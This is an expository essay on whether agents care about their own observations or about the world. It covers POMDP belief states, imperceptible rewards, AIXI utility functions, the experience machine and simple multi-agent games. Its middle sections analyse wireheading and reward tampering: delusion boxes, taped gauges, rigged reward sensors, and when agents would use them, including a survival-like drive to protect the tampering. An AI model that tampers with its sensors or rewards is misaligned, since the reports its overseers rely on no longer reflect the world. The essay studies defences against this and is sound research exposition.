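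The proof uses the same probabilities to calculate *v* and to average it. Suppose the keeper thinks the gauge is right nine times in ten, but it is right only six times in ten. When she plans, both methods still give 0.8 for the heater because both use her mistaken beliefs. But if she recorded the value of each actual history, those values would average 0.68 on nights with the heater on and 0.39 on nights with it off. A keeper who learned from this record would estimate the heater's advantage as 0.29 instead of 0.5.

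She also has to remember whether she turned the heater on. In the table, a "warm" reading is worth 0.973 with the heater on and 0.794 with it off. If she forgets, the value of a reading depends on how often she turns the heater on. If she does so half the time, "warm" is worth 0.917 and "cold" 0.120. With these values, turning the heater on is worth 0.709 and leaving it off 0.391, an advantage of 0.32 for turning it on. If fuel cost 0.4, she would wrongly leave the heater off.

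Knowing her own policy doesn't solve this. It may let her work out what she must have done, but the value of a reading still changes with each policy she considers, so no single set of averages can compare them. (The earlier values of 1.125 and −0.125 do work without memory, but not every link allows such values.)

*Partial Observability*, a set of lecture slides by Sutton and Barto, shows how much an agent can learn about its state by remembering its actions. An agent moves left or right among four states, numbered 0 to 3, and sees only whether it is at the goal, state 2, so the other three states look the same to it. After reaching the goal, it lands at random in state 0, 1 or 3. If it moves right and doesn't see the goal, it is in state 1 or state 3 with equal probability. If it moves right again and still doesn't see the goal, it must be in state 3, against the wall. Had it moved left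 the first time and not seen the goal, it would have been in state 0.

Timing matters because later actions can affect the world too. If *u* is about the plants in spring, the value of a history in December depends on what the keeper will do in January, and therefore on her policy. We avoid this by valuing her last history, when she has no choices left. If she leaves the job in February, her last history ends then, so we value it at the average condition of the plants in spring, given what she had done and seen.

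### Belief states

An agent's complete history grows with every step, but a summary of it can be enough for choosing actions. Mahajan's notes call such a summary an *information state* if, combined with the current action, it predicts both the current cost or reward and the next information state as well as the whole history does. In one exercise, a machine wears out and its owner can stop it for inspection. The owner needs to remember only the machine's condition after the last inspection or repair and how long ago that was. In another, the agent learns the exact state a few steps late, and needs to remember only the latest state it has learned and its actions from that step onward.

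The belief state is an information state for every POMDP. When the keeper turns the heater on and sees "warm", she updates her probability of a warm room to 0.973. She needs both her action and the reading to make this update, but she can forget them afterwards.

Control theorists worked this out in the 1960s. Monahan (1982), in *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, credits Striebel with proving that the belief state is sufficient for a wide class of problems. He dates the finite-horizon models of Aoki and of Åström (1965), in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, to about the same time. Monahan compares the agent to a frog in fog that can't be sure which lily pad it is on. The frog always knows the probability it assigns to each pad, so we can treat those probabilities as the state. The POMDP then becomes an ordinary decision process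 with a fully observed state, but it has infinitely many states. The immediate reward in belief state *b* is the average Σ b(w) u(w), which is our *v*.

This reward is a linear function of the probabilities. A value function *v* over belief states restates a preference *u* over world states exactly when *v* is linear, and *u*(w) is then the value of being certain of *w*. A keeper who only wants to know the temperature, whatever it is, might value a belief state at the probability of the more likely room. Certainty of either room is worth 1 to her, so *u* would have to be 1 for both rooms, and every belief state would have to be worth 1. But a belief state that gives each room a probability of 1/2 is worth only 1/2 to her, so no *u* produces her values.

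Once later choices come in, the value of a belief state is no longer linear, even for an agent who cares only about the world. Suppose the room keeper has seedlings that are worth 1 in a warm greenhouse, 0 in a cold one, and 0.7 if she keeps them in the kitchen. With probability *b* of a warm room, her best choice is worth the larger of *b* and 0.7. At *b* = 0.8, she would put them in the greenhouse and expect 0.8. If she can look at the gauge first, she will use the greenhouse after "warm" and the kitchen after "cold", and expect

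0.74 × 0.973 + 0.26 × 0.7 = 0.902.

So the look is worth about 0.1 to her, although she doesn't value information for its own sake. Smallwood and Sondik's *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (1973) showed that when a finite number of steps remain, the best achievable payoff always has this shape, a convex function of the probabilities made of straight pieces. The paper also gave an algorithm that uses this fact to find the best policy.

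*Sondik, et al., 1973* (2016), a summary of their paper, lists the assumption that the agent doesn't directly observe its reward. This matters for the keeper because if someone paid her each morning according to the true temperature, the payment would reveal the temperature, and she would have to count the payment among her observations.

### Rewards the agent never sees

Many people care about results they will never see. Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, gives the example of Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates to a malaria charity to save someone in Africa. Kosoy defines a "perceived effective reward", the expected reward given the history, and notes that it preserves the expected utility of every policy. But it doesn't preserve *Bayesian regret*, the gap between what the agent expects to get and what it would get if it knew the true environment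 from the start.

Kosoy's example has two actions and only one possible observation. Under one hypothesis, the first action always leads to a state worth 1 and the second to a state worth 0. Under the other, it is the reverse. The starting state is worth 1/2. If the two hypotheses are equally likely, every history has a perceived reward of 1/2, whatever the agent does. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total is 0.5 × 10 = 5. An agent that knew the true hypothesis would get an actual reward of 0.5 + 9 = 9.5, so the regret is 4.5. In terms of perceived reward, the regret is zero because, as Kosoy explains, the better-informed agent would know how the environment behaves but would have to calculate its rewards as though it didn't.

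The same problem arises with the greenhouse and its indistinguishable twin, where the "heater" switch runs a cooler. If the keeper gives each greenhouse probability 1/2, every history is worth 1/2. If she gives the original greenhouse probability 0.9, turning the switch on is worth 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58 and leaving it off is worth 0.18. The restated preference is correct in both cases. But no reading can change the 0.9, so her choice depends entirely on a belief she cannot test.

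Kosoy proposes avoiding such cases by restricting what rewards can depend on. An *instrumental state* is a complete set of predictions, giving the probability of every series of observations after every course of action. The cold original and the warm twin are the same instrumental state, so a reward function over instrumental states must value them equally. The function must also be continuous, and it must give a mixture of states the weighted average of their rewards. For example, no experiment could distinguish an even mixture of two instrumental states from a coin toss between them, so the mixture's reward must be halfway between theirs.

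She proves that these *instrumental reward functions* are exactly the ones an agent could estimate by experiment. For each of them, the agent can follow a procedure that is certain to stop and score the results so that the average score equals the reward of the state in which the procedure began. If the twin is ruled out and the keeper can read the gauge before the temperature changes, one reading is enough, with "warm" scored as 1.125 and "cold" as −0.125.

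The agent doesn't have to run the experiment all the time. Kosoy imagines a machine that wants paperclips and can make them only inside a closed box, by pulling levers. It can open a shutter to look in, but this sets off the manipulators inside and ruins the paperclips. The machine can use the shutter to learn which levers work. After that, it has to keep the shutter closed to have any paperclips, so it can't see them. In another example, a robot must sort gold and silver balls by weight. It sees every ball clearly, but has to weigh some to learn which metal is heavier.

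Kosoy proves an upper bound on the regret for problems like the robot's, where the agent can see the state but may not know its value. The bound shrinks towards zero as the agent becomes more patient, but it is larger when the experiments take longer. The result assumes that the agent can recover from its mistakes.

She also considers rewards that depend on the history as well as the instrumental state, which she calls *semi-instrumental*. An agent that forgets its history may never be able to estimate such a reward again. For any policy, there is also a semi-instrumental reward function that makes it the best one, such as a function that rewards the agent for doing whatever the policy prescribes. So although every world-state preference can be rewritten as a preference over histories, a preference over histories need not come from any sensible concern about the world.

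### Utility over histories in AIXI

AIXI values only the rewards in its percepts. Heinisch, in *Universal agents and utility functions*, replaces these with a utility function over the whole history of actions and percepts, to tie the agent's goal to patterns in its environment. She concedes that describing those patterns is the hard part. Mennen (2012), in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, objects that this utility function "still only takes what the agent can see". He would apply it to the program *q* that runs the world, together with the agent's sequence of actions *y*, so that the agent maximizes the expected value of U(q, y).

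For an agent with a finite lifetime, the law of total expectation turns Mennen's proposal back into Heinisch's. AIXI gives a program of length ℓ(q) the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)). For a history with actions *y* and observations *x*, let

v(y, x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) U(q, y) ÷ Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)),

where both sums run over the programs that answer the actions *y* with the observations *x*. An agent that maximizes this *v* over histories makes the same choices as Mennen's. His complaint is fair as a warning to anyone who tries to write down a utility function over histories by hand, since it is easy to reward appearances by mistake. But histories can express everything his own agent would act on. A commenter on Heinisch's post asked how a machine could distinguish real from apparent utility with nothing but sensory data. The formula answers this only in part, because someone still has to specify *U* for programs that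 describe the world in wildly different ways.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to a wide class of utility functions over histories, with or without rewards. The functions must be continuous, meaning that two histories have nearly the same utility if they agree for long enough. Without this condition, there may be no best policy. Mennen gives an example in which the agent outputs *a* or *b* at each step. Its utility is 1 − 1/n if it first outputs *b* at step *n*, and 0 if it never does. Outputting *b* one step later is always better, so an agent that always takes the better option waits forever and gets 0.

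### Histories that end

Some of the programs that AIXI considers eventually stop producing percepts, and no algorithm can exclude them all. After certain histories, the probabilities of the next percepts therefore add up to less than 1. Researchers have often treated the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, which requires a utility function that assigns values to finite histories. Wyeth and Hutter argue that it is as natural to treat it as ignorance, since the program has merely stopped making predictions. Many probability distributions are then compatible with what the agent knows, and it needs a rule for choosing a policy despite that uncertainty. Wyeth and Hutter study a pessimistic rule, which scores each policy by its lowest expected utility under any of those distributions.

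Treating the end of an interaction as death rather than ignorance can reverse a decision. In one of their examples, the agent picks 1 or 2 at each step and receives that number as its reward, with successive rewards weighted by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Each time it picks 2, the interaction ends with probability 1/2 before the reward arrives. Always picking 1 is worth 1. If the end is death and a dead agent receives 0, always picking 2 is worth 2/3, so the agent should pick 1. If the end is ignorance, the worst that can follow is a reward of 1 at every step from then on, because 0 isn't a possible reward in this environment. Always picking 2 is worth 4/3 even in that worst case, so the agent should pick 2.

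The two interpretations agree when 0 is the lowest possible reward, because the worst continuation then gives the same reward as death. If all rewards are negative, an agent that treats the missing probability as death has a reason to seek it, since a reward of 0 is better than a negative one. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. They also admit that ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism.

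Neither interpretation is much help to an agent that cares about what happens after it stops running, because a stopped program may contain no description of the later world. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* discusses a robot bodyguard that can save its client only by blocking the bullets and being destroyed. One way to model its destruction is to have it receive the same special observation forever afterwards. All later states then count as one instrumental state with one reward, whether or not the client lives, so the robot has no reason to make its sacrifice depend on the client's chances of survival.

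We can still define a suitable preference over histories by valuing the robot's last history before the shots hit, instead of later ones. Suppose the client survives with probability 0.9 if the robot blocks the bullets and 0.2 if it stands aside. The robot's last history is then worth 0.9 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. Assigning these values requires a model of the world that continues after the robot's observations stop. Kosoy allows for such models, with many "dead" states that look the same to the agent but have different rewards. However, the agent is then no longer guaranteed to learn what those rewards are.

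### Does the agent care about its information or about the world?

Since *v* and *u* rank every policy alike, one might say that there is no fact about which of them the agent cares about. The greenhouse example offers some support for this. The room keeper's value for a belief state is her probability that the room is warm, and someone who only wanted to be *confident* that the room was warm could have the same values. As long as both update their beliefs correctly, neither can expect to become more confident except by making a warm room more likely. They would act differently only if one of them could interfere with her gauge or her memory.

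But the two preferences are satisfied under different conditions. Suppose a thief takes Alice's donation and she never finds out. She got what she wanted if she wanted a history that made saved lives likely, but not if she wanted someone to be saved. Wanting someone to be saved is clearly the better description of Alice's preference, because she would be upset to learn of the theft and would not think her wish had been fulfilled up to that point. The same distinction applies to regret as Kosoy defines it, which measures a loss that never appears in the perceived reward.

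The way we calculate *v* is another reason to treat the keeper's preference as one about the world. With two actions and two readings a night, she has 4³⁰ possible histories after a month, or about 10¹⁸. We can calculate the values of all these histories from two numbers for the room and a model of the greenhouse. Without the room, we couldn't explain why a "warm" reading is worth 0.973 after one action and 0.794 after another. *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* (Aronowitz, 2024) describes recent work suggesting that people may represent both the expected value of actions and the intrinsic reward of outcomes. In those terms, *v* is a value that the keeper works out from *u*.

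If an engineer tells her that the gauge is right only six times in ten, she will lower the value of "heater on, 'warm'" from 0.973 to 0.857, while a warm room is worth as much to her as before. This is further evidence that she does not value the history for its own sake, since an agent that did would have no reason to revise its value. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because an ideal agent would have allowed for unreliable gauges from the start. For that agent, the engineer's remark is just another observation, which produces a longer history with its own fixed value, and *v* never changes. The argument therefore works best for people, who regularly learn things that their models left out.

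It is harder to say what an agent cares about if it contains only the finished table of values and no model of a room. A designer who cared about the room might have calculated and installed the table. The agent would then keep the room as warm as the keeper would, as long as the designer's model was right. But if the gauge were replaced with a less reliable one, the agent would have no way to work out new values.

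## What happens when the agent can change how the world affects its own state?

Suppose the keeper can also leave the heater off and tape a card over her own gauge so that it always reads "warm". The card doesn't affect the temperature. As before, the room will be warm with probability 0.8 if she turns the heater on and 0.3 if she doesn't.

| Action | Chance of a warm room | Chance of a "warm" reading | Value if "warm" counts 1.125 and "cold" −0.125 | Value if only the room counts |
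|---|---|---|---|---|
| heater on | 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| heater off | 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| heater off, gauge taped | 0.3 | 1 | 1.125 | 0.3 |

With the values 1.125 and −0.125, readings from a 90% gauge gave the same expected score as the room itself, and they still do in the first two rows. In the third row, the tape scores higher than a room that is certain to be warm, because the values compensate for occasional wrong "cold" readings, which a taped gauge never gives.

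The earlier results assumed that no action changes the link between the world and the agent's state. Now the probability of agent state *i* in world *w* depends on the action *a*, so we write it as K_a(i | w). The average value of *v* in each world can therefore change with the action. With no tape on the gauge, that average is 1 for a warm room and 0 for a cold one. With the tape on, it is 1.125 for both.

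Other values for the readings don't help. Let "warm" be worth *x* and "cold" be worth *y*. The heater is then worth 0.74x + 0.26y, leaving it off is worth 0.34x + 0.66y, and the tape is worth *x*. The heater beats the tape only if *y* is larger than *x*, but in that case leaving the heater off beats the heater. So no keeper who cares only about tonight's reading puts the heater first. (A keeper who values whole histories can, because she can give "taped the gauge, saw 'warm'" its own value of 0.3.)

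### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied a general version of the tape. Their agents resemble AIXI, and the environment has two parts, an inner environment and a *delusion box*. The inner environment produces an observation, which goes through the box before it reaches the agent. The agent programs the box, which maps observations to observations. Each action consists of a program for the box and an ordinary action for the inner environment. At first the box passes observations on unchanged.

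They compared four agents with different utility functions:

| Agent | What it values | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| reinforcement-learning | the reward that comes with each observation | sets the reward to 1, the maximum, at every step |
| goal-seeking | observations that count as reaching a goal, the sooner the better | produces the shortest series of observations that counts |
| prediction-seeking | predicting its next observation correctly | produces a series that is easy to predict |
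| knowledge-seeking | ruling out as many possible environments as it can | does not use it consistently |

A short calculation gives an upper limit on the probability at which the reinforcement-learning agent starts using the box. Let P be the agent's probability that the box exists, and let *r* be the average reward per step it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P per step, because the reward is 1 if the box exists. Not using it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), which assumes that the agent would always get the maximum reward if there were no box. The agent therefore starts using the box, at the latest, when P exceeds 1 ÷ (2 − r). This threshold is about 0.83 if r is 0.8, and about 0.67 if r is 0.5.

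The goal-seeking agent's utility halves with each step of delay. If it can fake success in three steps but would need ten to actually reach the goal, it uses the box once P exceeds 2^(3 − 10), or 1/128. The prediction-seeking agent makes fewer errors in learning that a box exists than in learning everything about its environment. Suppose it gave the true environment a prior probability of 1/1,024 and all environments with boxes a combined probability of 1/8. Each error rules out at least half of what it still thought possible, so it needs about ten errors to identify the true environment but only about three to learn that a box exists. Once it knows that, it can feed itself a predictable series and make no more errors.

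The knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing from this. It wrote the box's program, so the faked observations tell it nothing about the inner environment.

Ring and Orseau call these claims "statements" and the reasoning behind them "arguments", and avoid the words "theorem" and "proof". Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, agrees that the arguments are not complete proofs. The calculation for the reinforcement-learning agent is nearly a complete proof, if we grant Ring and Orseau's assumption that the agent has explored enough to be confident that the box exists. The argument for the knowledge-seeking agent is weaker because it covers an ideal agent that already knows its environment when it plans. Ring and Orseau only expect that an agent still learning would behave similarly.

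Still, the knowledge-seeking agent leaves the box alone, even though its preference is about its own information. An agent-state preference leads to tampering only if tampering can produce the preferred state, and tape can produce a "warm" reading without giving the agent knowledge of the temperature. Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best design for a general artificial intelligence. But giving up every other goal seems too great a sacrifice for untampered observations, since few people want an agent that is only curious. Such an agent, running a greenhouse, might turn the heater off on the coldest night of the year to see what happens.

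The reinforcement-learning agent can use the box and still observe the world, because it has to change only the reward in each observation. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace what they see, so they can no longer observe the world. This difference matters if something in the environment can alter or delete the agent. Ring and Orseau argue that in a simple case of this kind, the best reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent that wants only to survive. The box guarantees it the maximum reward, so it cares only about events that would stop it from using the box. Likewise, a gauge keeper who has taped her gauge stops caring about the heater but still cares whether anyone is about to remove the tape.

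### Computing utility from a learned model

Researchers call this sort of tampering *wireheading*, after a 1954 experiment in which rats neglected their food to press a bar that sent current into the reward centres of their brains. Hibbard noticed that people often resist it, and used himself as an example. He can't see or hear his dogs, so he believes that they are resting in the kitchen, and that belief makes him satisfied with how they are. If he watches a film, his eyes and ears take in things that aren't happening, but his beliefs about the dogs stay the same.

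He proposes that an artificial agent should work in the same way:

1. The agent looks for the program that best explains its history. A good program makes the history probable and is also short.
2. The program has variables of its own, such as one for the temperature of a room. A specification written by the designer picks out the variable that matters.
3. The agent calculates utility from that variable. It usually can't be certain of the variable's value, so it takes an average.

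With *q* for the program and *z* for a possible course of its internal variables, the utility of a history *h* is

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z), summed over all *z*.

This is much like the value of a history in the previous section, except that the agent has to learn the model first. The history includes the agent's actions, so the agent knows when it has faked an observation. Hibbard therefore sees no conflict with Ring and Orseau's results, which he takes to be about utility functions that depend only on observations.

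One of his two examples amounts to guessing the position of a switch. The position, on or off, is chosen at random every four steps and stays fixed in between. At each step the agent guesses the next position, getting 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. It normally sees the switch, but it can replace what it sees with anything it likes.

The agent first has to discover, by experimenting during a training period, that there is a switch behind its observations. Suppose it sees the position change to "on", fakes an observation of "off" for a step or two, then stops faking and sees "on" again. Something other than the observation must have stored the position in the meantime, so the agent's model needs a separate variable for the switch. The designer's specification, "the environment variable that is observed", then refers to that variable.

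If the agent keeps watching, it can predict the switch with certainty on three steps out of four and has an even chance of being right on the fourth, so its average score is (3 × 1 + 0.5) ÷ 4 = 0.875. If it always fakes its observations, it loses track of the switch and averages 0.5, so it chooses to keep watching. If its utility had instead depended on whether the guess matched what it saw, it could have shown itself its own guess at every step and scored 1.

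The agent in this example can't move the switch. It leaves its observations alone because it needs information to guess well. The room keeper may need information too, as she did when deciding where to put her seedlings, but her more basic reason not to bother with the tape is that it doesn't warm the room. Hibbard points out that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to look, so the need for information can't keep it from faking what it sees. The room keeper would still gain nothing from the tape in such a world, although she would lose nothing by it either.

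Under this proposal, the designer must write the specification before the agent has learned its model, without knowing what the model's variables will be. Hibbard imagines a utility function that is 1 when John Smith is healthy. The agent has to find things in its model that match "John Smith" and his health. If it can't, it either fails or keeps learning in case it finds a match later. Hibbard accepts that the method won't work in every environment, but expects it to work in the physical world, where designers know roughly what there is to find. He supports this with two examples but no general proof.

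Matching a utility function to nearly the right variable may be worse than finding no match. A detailed model of the greenhouse could have one variable for the temperature of the room and another for the temperature of the air around the sensor. If the utility function were attached to the second, the agent would have a reason to hold a candle under the sensor.

The model also has to be accurate. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, replies that inaccurate models cause much simpler disasters than wireheading. Someone who thinks a pistol is a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. He is right, but some inaccurate models do lead to tampering. An agent whose model treated the gauge's reading and the temperature as the same thing would tape the gauge and expect a warm room.

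### Learning values from a reward

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, accept that Hibbard's agents have no reason to wirehead, but worry that nobody can write the utility function. A goal like making people happy is hard to define in terms of an agent's internal variables, whereas anyone can reward an agent for results they like. So they propose *value reinforcement learning*, in which the agent treats its reward as evidence about an unknown utility function over world states and tries to maximize that function.

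In their model, the agent takes one action, which leads to a state *s*. A judge looks at *s* and gives a reward equal to the state's true utility. The agent sees this reward through a sensor that its action may have altered. It starts with a probability C(u) for each candidate utility function *u*. When it sees a reward *r*, it rules out every candidate that doesn't assign *r* to *s* and scales up the probabilities of the rest.

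This isn't enough to prevent wireheading. Every remaining candidate assigns *r* to the state, so the agent's estimate of the state's utility is *r*. The agent therefore chooses exactly as an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent would.

Everitt and Hutter illustrate the problem with a chess player that can reach either a neutral position or a loss. It has two candidate utility functions:

| Candidate | Probability | Neutral position | Loss |
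|---|---|---|---|
| first (the true one) | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| second | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the agent loses and rigs its sensor to report a reward of 1. Only the second candidate is consistent with that reading, and it assigns the loss a value of 1. The neutral position is worth only 0, so the agent loses on purpose and fakes the evidence that losing is good.

Their solution is to restrict which actions the agent may take. For each state an action might lead to, the reward probabilities the agent expects from its sensor must match those implied by its beliefs about the utility function. After a loss, those beliefs imply a reward of −1 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3. If the agent fixed the sensor at 1, it would expect a reward of 1 for certain, so the rule forbids that action.

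For a permitted action, the agent's expected belief after seeing the reward equals its present belief. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to look shouldn't make you think that milk is more likely, although seeing milk should. (Wireheading is like opening the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes.) They prove that the value of a permitted action is

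V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s), summed over states and candidates,

where B(s | a) is the probability that the action leads to state *s*. The observed reward has dropped out of the formula. A loss is now worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

The designer doesn't need to list the actions that count as tampering, because the agent can apply the rule using only its own beliefs. Some harmless tampering gets through. In the neutral position, for example, the agent may freeze its reward at 0, which is what it would have received anyway. (Everitt and Hutter say that it may also do this after a loss, but that doesn't fit their own definition, since neither candidate gives a loss 0.)

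They also ran a small simulation with 20 states, which combined five conditions of the world with four of the sensor. The reinforcement-learning agent always picked a state in which the sensor was stuck at the maximum reward. The other agent obeyed the rule, which under most settings permitted only states with an intact sensor. This checks the mathematics more than it tests the idea, because each agent could pick any state. The theory covers only one action and one reward, and it assumes that the two sets of probabilities agree whenever the sensor is intact. To ensure this, a designer would probably need to know of a few situations where nothing has interfered with the sensor.

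An appendix to their paper qualifies Hibbard's proposal. In their model, a state of the world includes the condition of the sensor, so a utility function over world states can assign each state the reward that the sensor reports there. An agent with that utility function will fix its sensor at the maximum. In the greenhouse, too, the gauge on the outer wall is as much a part of the world as the air inside. Someone who wants that gauge to show "warm", whether or not anyone looks at it, has a world-state preference and a good reason to use the tape. So a world-state preference removes the incentive to tamper only if it is about facts that the tampering doesn't change.

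### Is tampering a mistake?

Ring and Orseau remark that an agent using a delusion box is, from its own perspective, "just doing its job". In their work on Cartesian world models, Xu and Hubinger argue that how an agent tampers depends on what it values. An observation-based agent changes what it observes, for example by building a virtual reality, while an internal-based agent may put wires in its own brain. On this view, both agents get what they want, and tampering is a mistake only relative to a preference over states of the world. Agents that tamper might be just as puzzled by those that don't.

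Suppose the greenhouse heater is off and each keeper can choose between the tape and a drug that makes her remember "warm" whatever she saw. The gauge keeper prefers the tape, which guarantees a "warm" reading, while the drug leaves her chance of one at 0.34. The memory keeper prefers the drug, because she would misremember the taped reading one time in twenty. Neither option helps the room keeper. Xu and Hubinger also consider agents that value only their own actions, like twitch-bot. They find it unnatural to say either that such an agent is wireheading or that it isn't, and they take this as a hint that the concept of wireheading is confused.

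They are right about an agent that values readings for their own sake. But a keeper may have started scoring readings only as a shortcut to healthy plants. If she calculated 1.125 and −0.125 for an untaped gauge, and then taped it because the tape scores higher, she has made a mistake by her own standards, because her numbers were correct only for the link she calculated them from. An agent that thinks the tape warms the room is wrong about the facts. If someone who wanted a warm room built the gauge keeper, the builder made the mistake.

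### The experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether people would choose to tamper with everything they experience. In his thought experiment, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, a machine can give you any experiences you like, such as writing a great poem or being loved. While connected, you don't remember connecting, so everything seems real. Other people can use the machines too, so nobody needs you to stay behind. In the 1974 version you connect for two years at a time, and in the 1989 version for the rest of your life. Everitt and Hutter point out that a reinforcement-learning agent would enter the machine, while an agent with a utility function over world states would not.

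Nozick expected most people to refuse, and they do. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) gave the 1974 version to first-year marketing and philosophy students, and 66 of 79 (84%) chose reality. Many philosophers have used this reaction against hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly for the person living it.

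De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, questioned whether people refuse to enter the machine because they value reality. He reversed the scenario, asking undergraduates to imagine learning that they had been in a machine all their lives and to decide whether to leave. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54% chose reality when told nothing about their real life, 13% when they were really in a maximum-security prison, and 50% when they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco.

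De Brigard's explanation is *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for things as they are. People want to stay where they are, whether they think they live in reality or imagine that they live in a machine. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he adds that risk aversion may play a part.

Weijers tried to reduce the bias by asking about a stranger, Boris, who has already spent half his life in a machine and has had most of his enjoyable experiences there. Of the 77 students who got this version, 55% chose the machine for him. In an earlier round, 75 of 124 students (60%) recommended the machine when the scenario included this divided past, compared with 45 of 93 (48%) when it did not.

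| Experiment | Choice | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers, Nozick's version | connect or stay in reality | 79 students | 84% chose reality |
| De Brigard, no description | leave the machine or stay | undergraduates | 54% chose reality |
| De Brigard, prison | leave the machine or stay | 24 undergraduates | 13% chose reality |
| De Brigard, Monaco | leave the machine or stay | undergraduates | 50% chose reality |
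| Weijers, Boris | machine or reality for a stranger | 77 students | 55% chose the machine |

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives only the 13% figure for De Brigard's experiment, which makes the reversal look larger than it was. That figure is from the prison version, and a dislike of prison explains it at least as well as status quo bias does. The Monaco version is better evidence of status quo bias. A person who cared about reality would leave, and one who cared only about pleasure would probably leave too, but half the participants stayed.

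Basil Smith, another critic of these experiments, explains such results differently. According to *Experience machine experiments*, a report on a later survey, he suggests that people may want to keep the relationships they already have, which would be reasonable. Smith also objected to De Brigard's small samples of students. Weijers replies that when Smith ran a similar scenario with a more varied group from two countries, the result differed from De Brigard's by only 12 percentage points.

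These studies are about what makes a life good for the person living it, so their critics and defenders try to set aside answers about other people. Some of Weijers's students refused the machine because they had responsibilities to others. In a 2018 study by Löhr, one philosopher wrote of being unable to ignore "my husband and son". The encyclopedia's entry treats such answers as failures to accept the terms of the thought experiment. But they are among the most direct evidence that people have world-state preferences, because a parent who refuses the machine for a son's sake cares about the son himself and would not accept a perfect simulation in his place.

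When Hindriks and Douven (2018) replaced the machine with a pill, the share of people who chose pleasure rose from 29% to 53%. The entry explains that the pill changes how people feel but leaves their perception of the world intact, so the two scenarios test different things. In Xu and Hubinger's distinction, the machine takes over a person's observations, while the pill acts on her internal states. Someone who has taken the pill can still see whether her son needs help. Many people may therefore be willing to alter their feelings as long as they can still learn about the things they care about.

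The most direct test of an agent-state preference keeps the agent's state the same and changes only the world. In a comparison Roger Crisp proposed in 2006, two lives feel exactly alike from the inside, but in one the person really writes a great novel and makes scientific discoveries, and in the other it all happens in a machine. Anyone who cares only about experiences must be indifferent between them. When Rowland (2017) asked people which of two equally pleasant lives a stranger should choose, more than 90% picked the one in touch with reality. But he didn't let them answer that the lives were equally good. If indifferent participants had picked at random, about half of them would have chosen the other life, so fewer than a fifth of all participants could have been indifferent. They may have favored "reality", though, because it is the more respectable answer.

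## What changes when several agents share one world?

When the keeper tapes over her gauge, she changes only what she sees. If two keepers heat their greenhouses from one boiler, each can change the other's circumstances as well as her own. In this section, an agent's state means a keeper's personal circumstances, such as how warm her greenhouse is and how well her plants are doing.

Each keeper can draw low or high heat. The table shows how good the result is for each of them, with the first keeper's number first.

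| | Second keeper draws low | Second keeper draws high |
|---|---|---|
| First keeper draws low | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| First keeper draws high | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose a keeper cares only about her own greenhouse. If her neighbour draws low, drawing high gives her 4 instead of 3, and if her neighbour draws high, it gives her 2 instead of 1. Drawing high is therefore *dominant*, meaning better for her whatever the neighbour does. Now suppose she ranks states of the world by the sum of her number and her neighbour's. The sum is 6 if both draw low, 5 if one draws high and 4 if both do, so drawing low is dominant.

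Drawing high always adds 1 to a keeper's own number and takes 2 from her neighbour's. Two keepers who care only about their own greenhouses therefore both draw high and get 2 each, although they would have had 3 each if neither had. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The keepers get 3 each if both care about the sum, but if only one does, she gets 1.

A keeper can also care about her neighbour without acting on it. If she gives her neighbour's number a fraction *α* of the weight she gives her own, drawing high changes her total by 1 − 2*α*, so she draws low only if *α* is more than 1/2. If *α* is 0.4, she draws high, just like a keeper who cares only about herself.

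### What a selfish keeper needs to know

A keeper who cares only about her own greenhouse still has to understand what happens outside it, because its temperature depends on the joint action. In the table, she can choose without predicting what her neighbour will do, because high is always better for her. But suppose the boiler shuts down when both draw high, leaving each keeper with 0. Then high is better for her only if the neighbour draws low. If the neighbour draws high with probability *q*, high is worth 4(1 − *q*) and low is worth 3(1 − *q*) + *q*, so she should draw high only if *q* is below 1/2.

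To estimate *q*, she may have to consider what her neighbour grows, what the neighbour's gauge shows, and what the neighbour expects *her* to do. Her preference is about only one greenhouse, but she needs a model of both greenhouses, the boiler, and the neighbour's mind.

Once she has *q*, though, she can ignore the rest. *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (2019) studies summaries like this, which condense the other agents' effect on one agent's part of the world. In some problems the summary doesn't depend on the agent's history, for example when the agents affect each other only through events that happen at most once and that nobody observes. But a summary can go out of date. If the neighbour replaces her tomatoes with orchids, *q* may change, and the keeper needs the larger model again to recalculate it.

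### Separate boilers

If each keeper instead has her own boiler, low heat is worth 3 to her and high heat 4, whatever her neighbour does. A keeper who cares only about her own greenhouse draws high heat. A keeper who cares about the sum of both keepers' values does too, because it raises the sum from 6 to 7, or from 7 to 8 if her neighbour also draws high heat.

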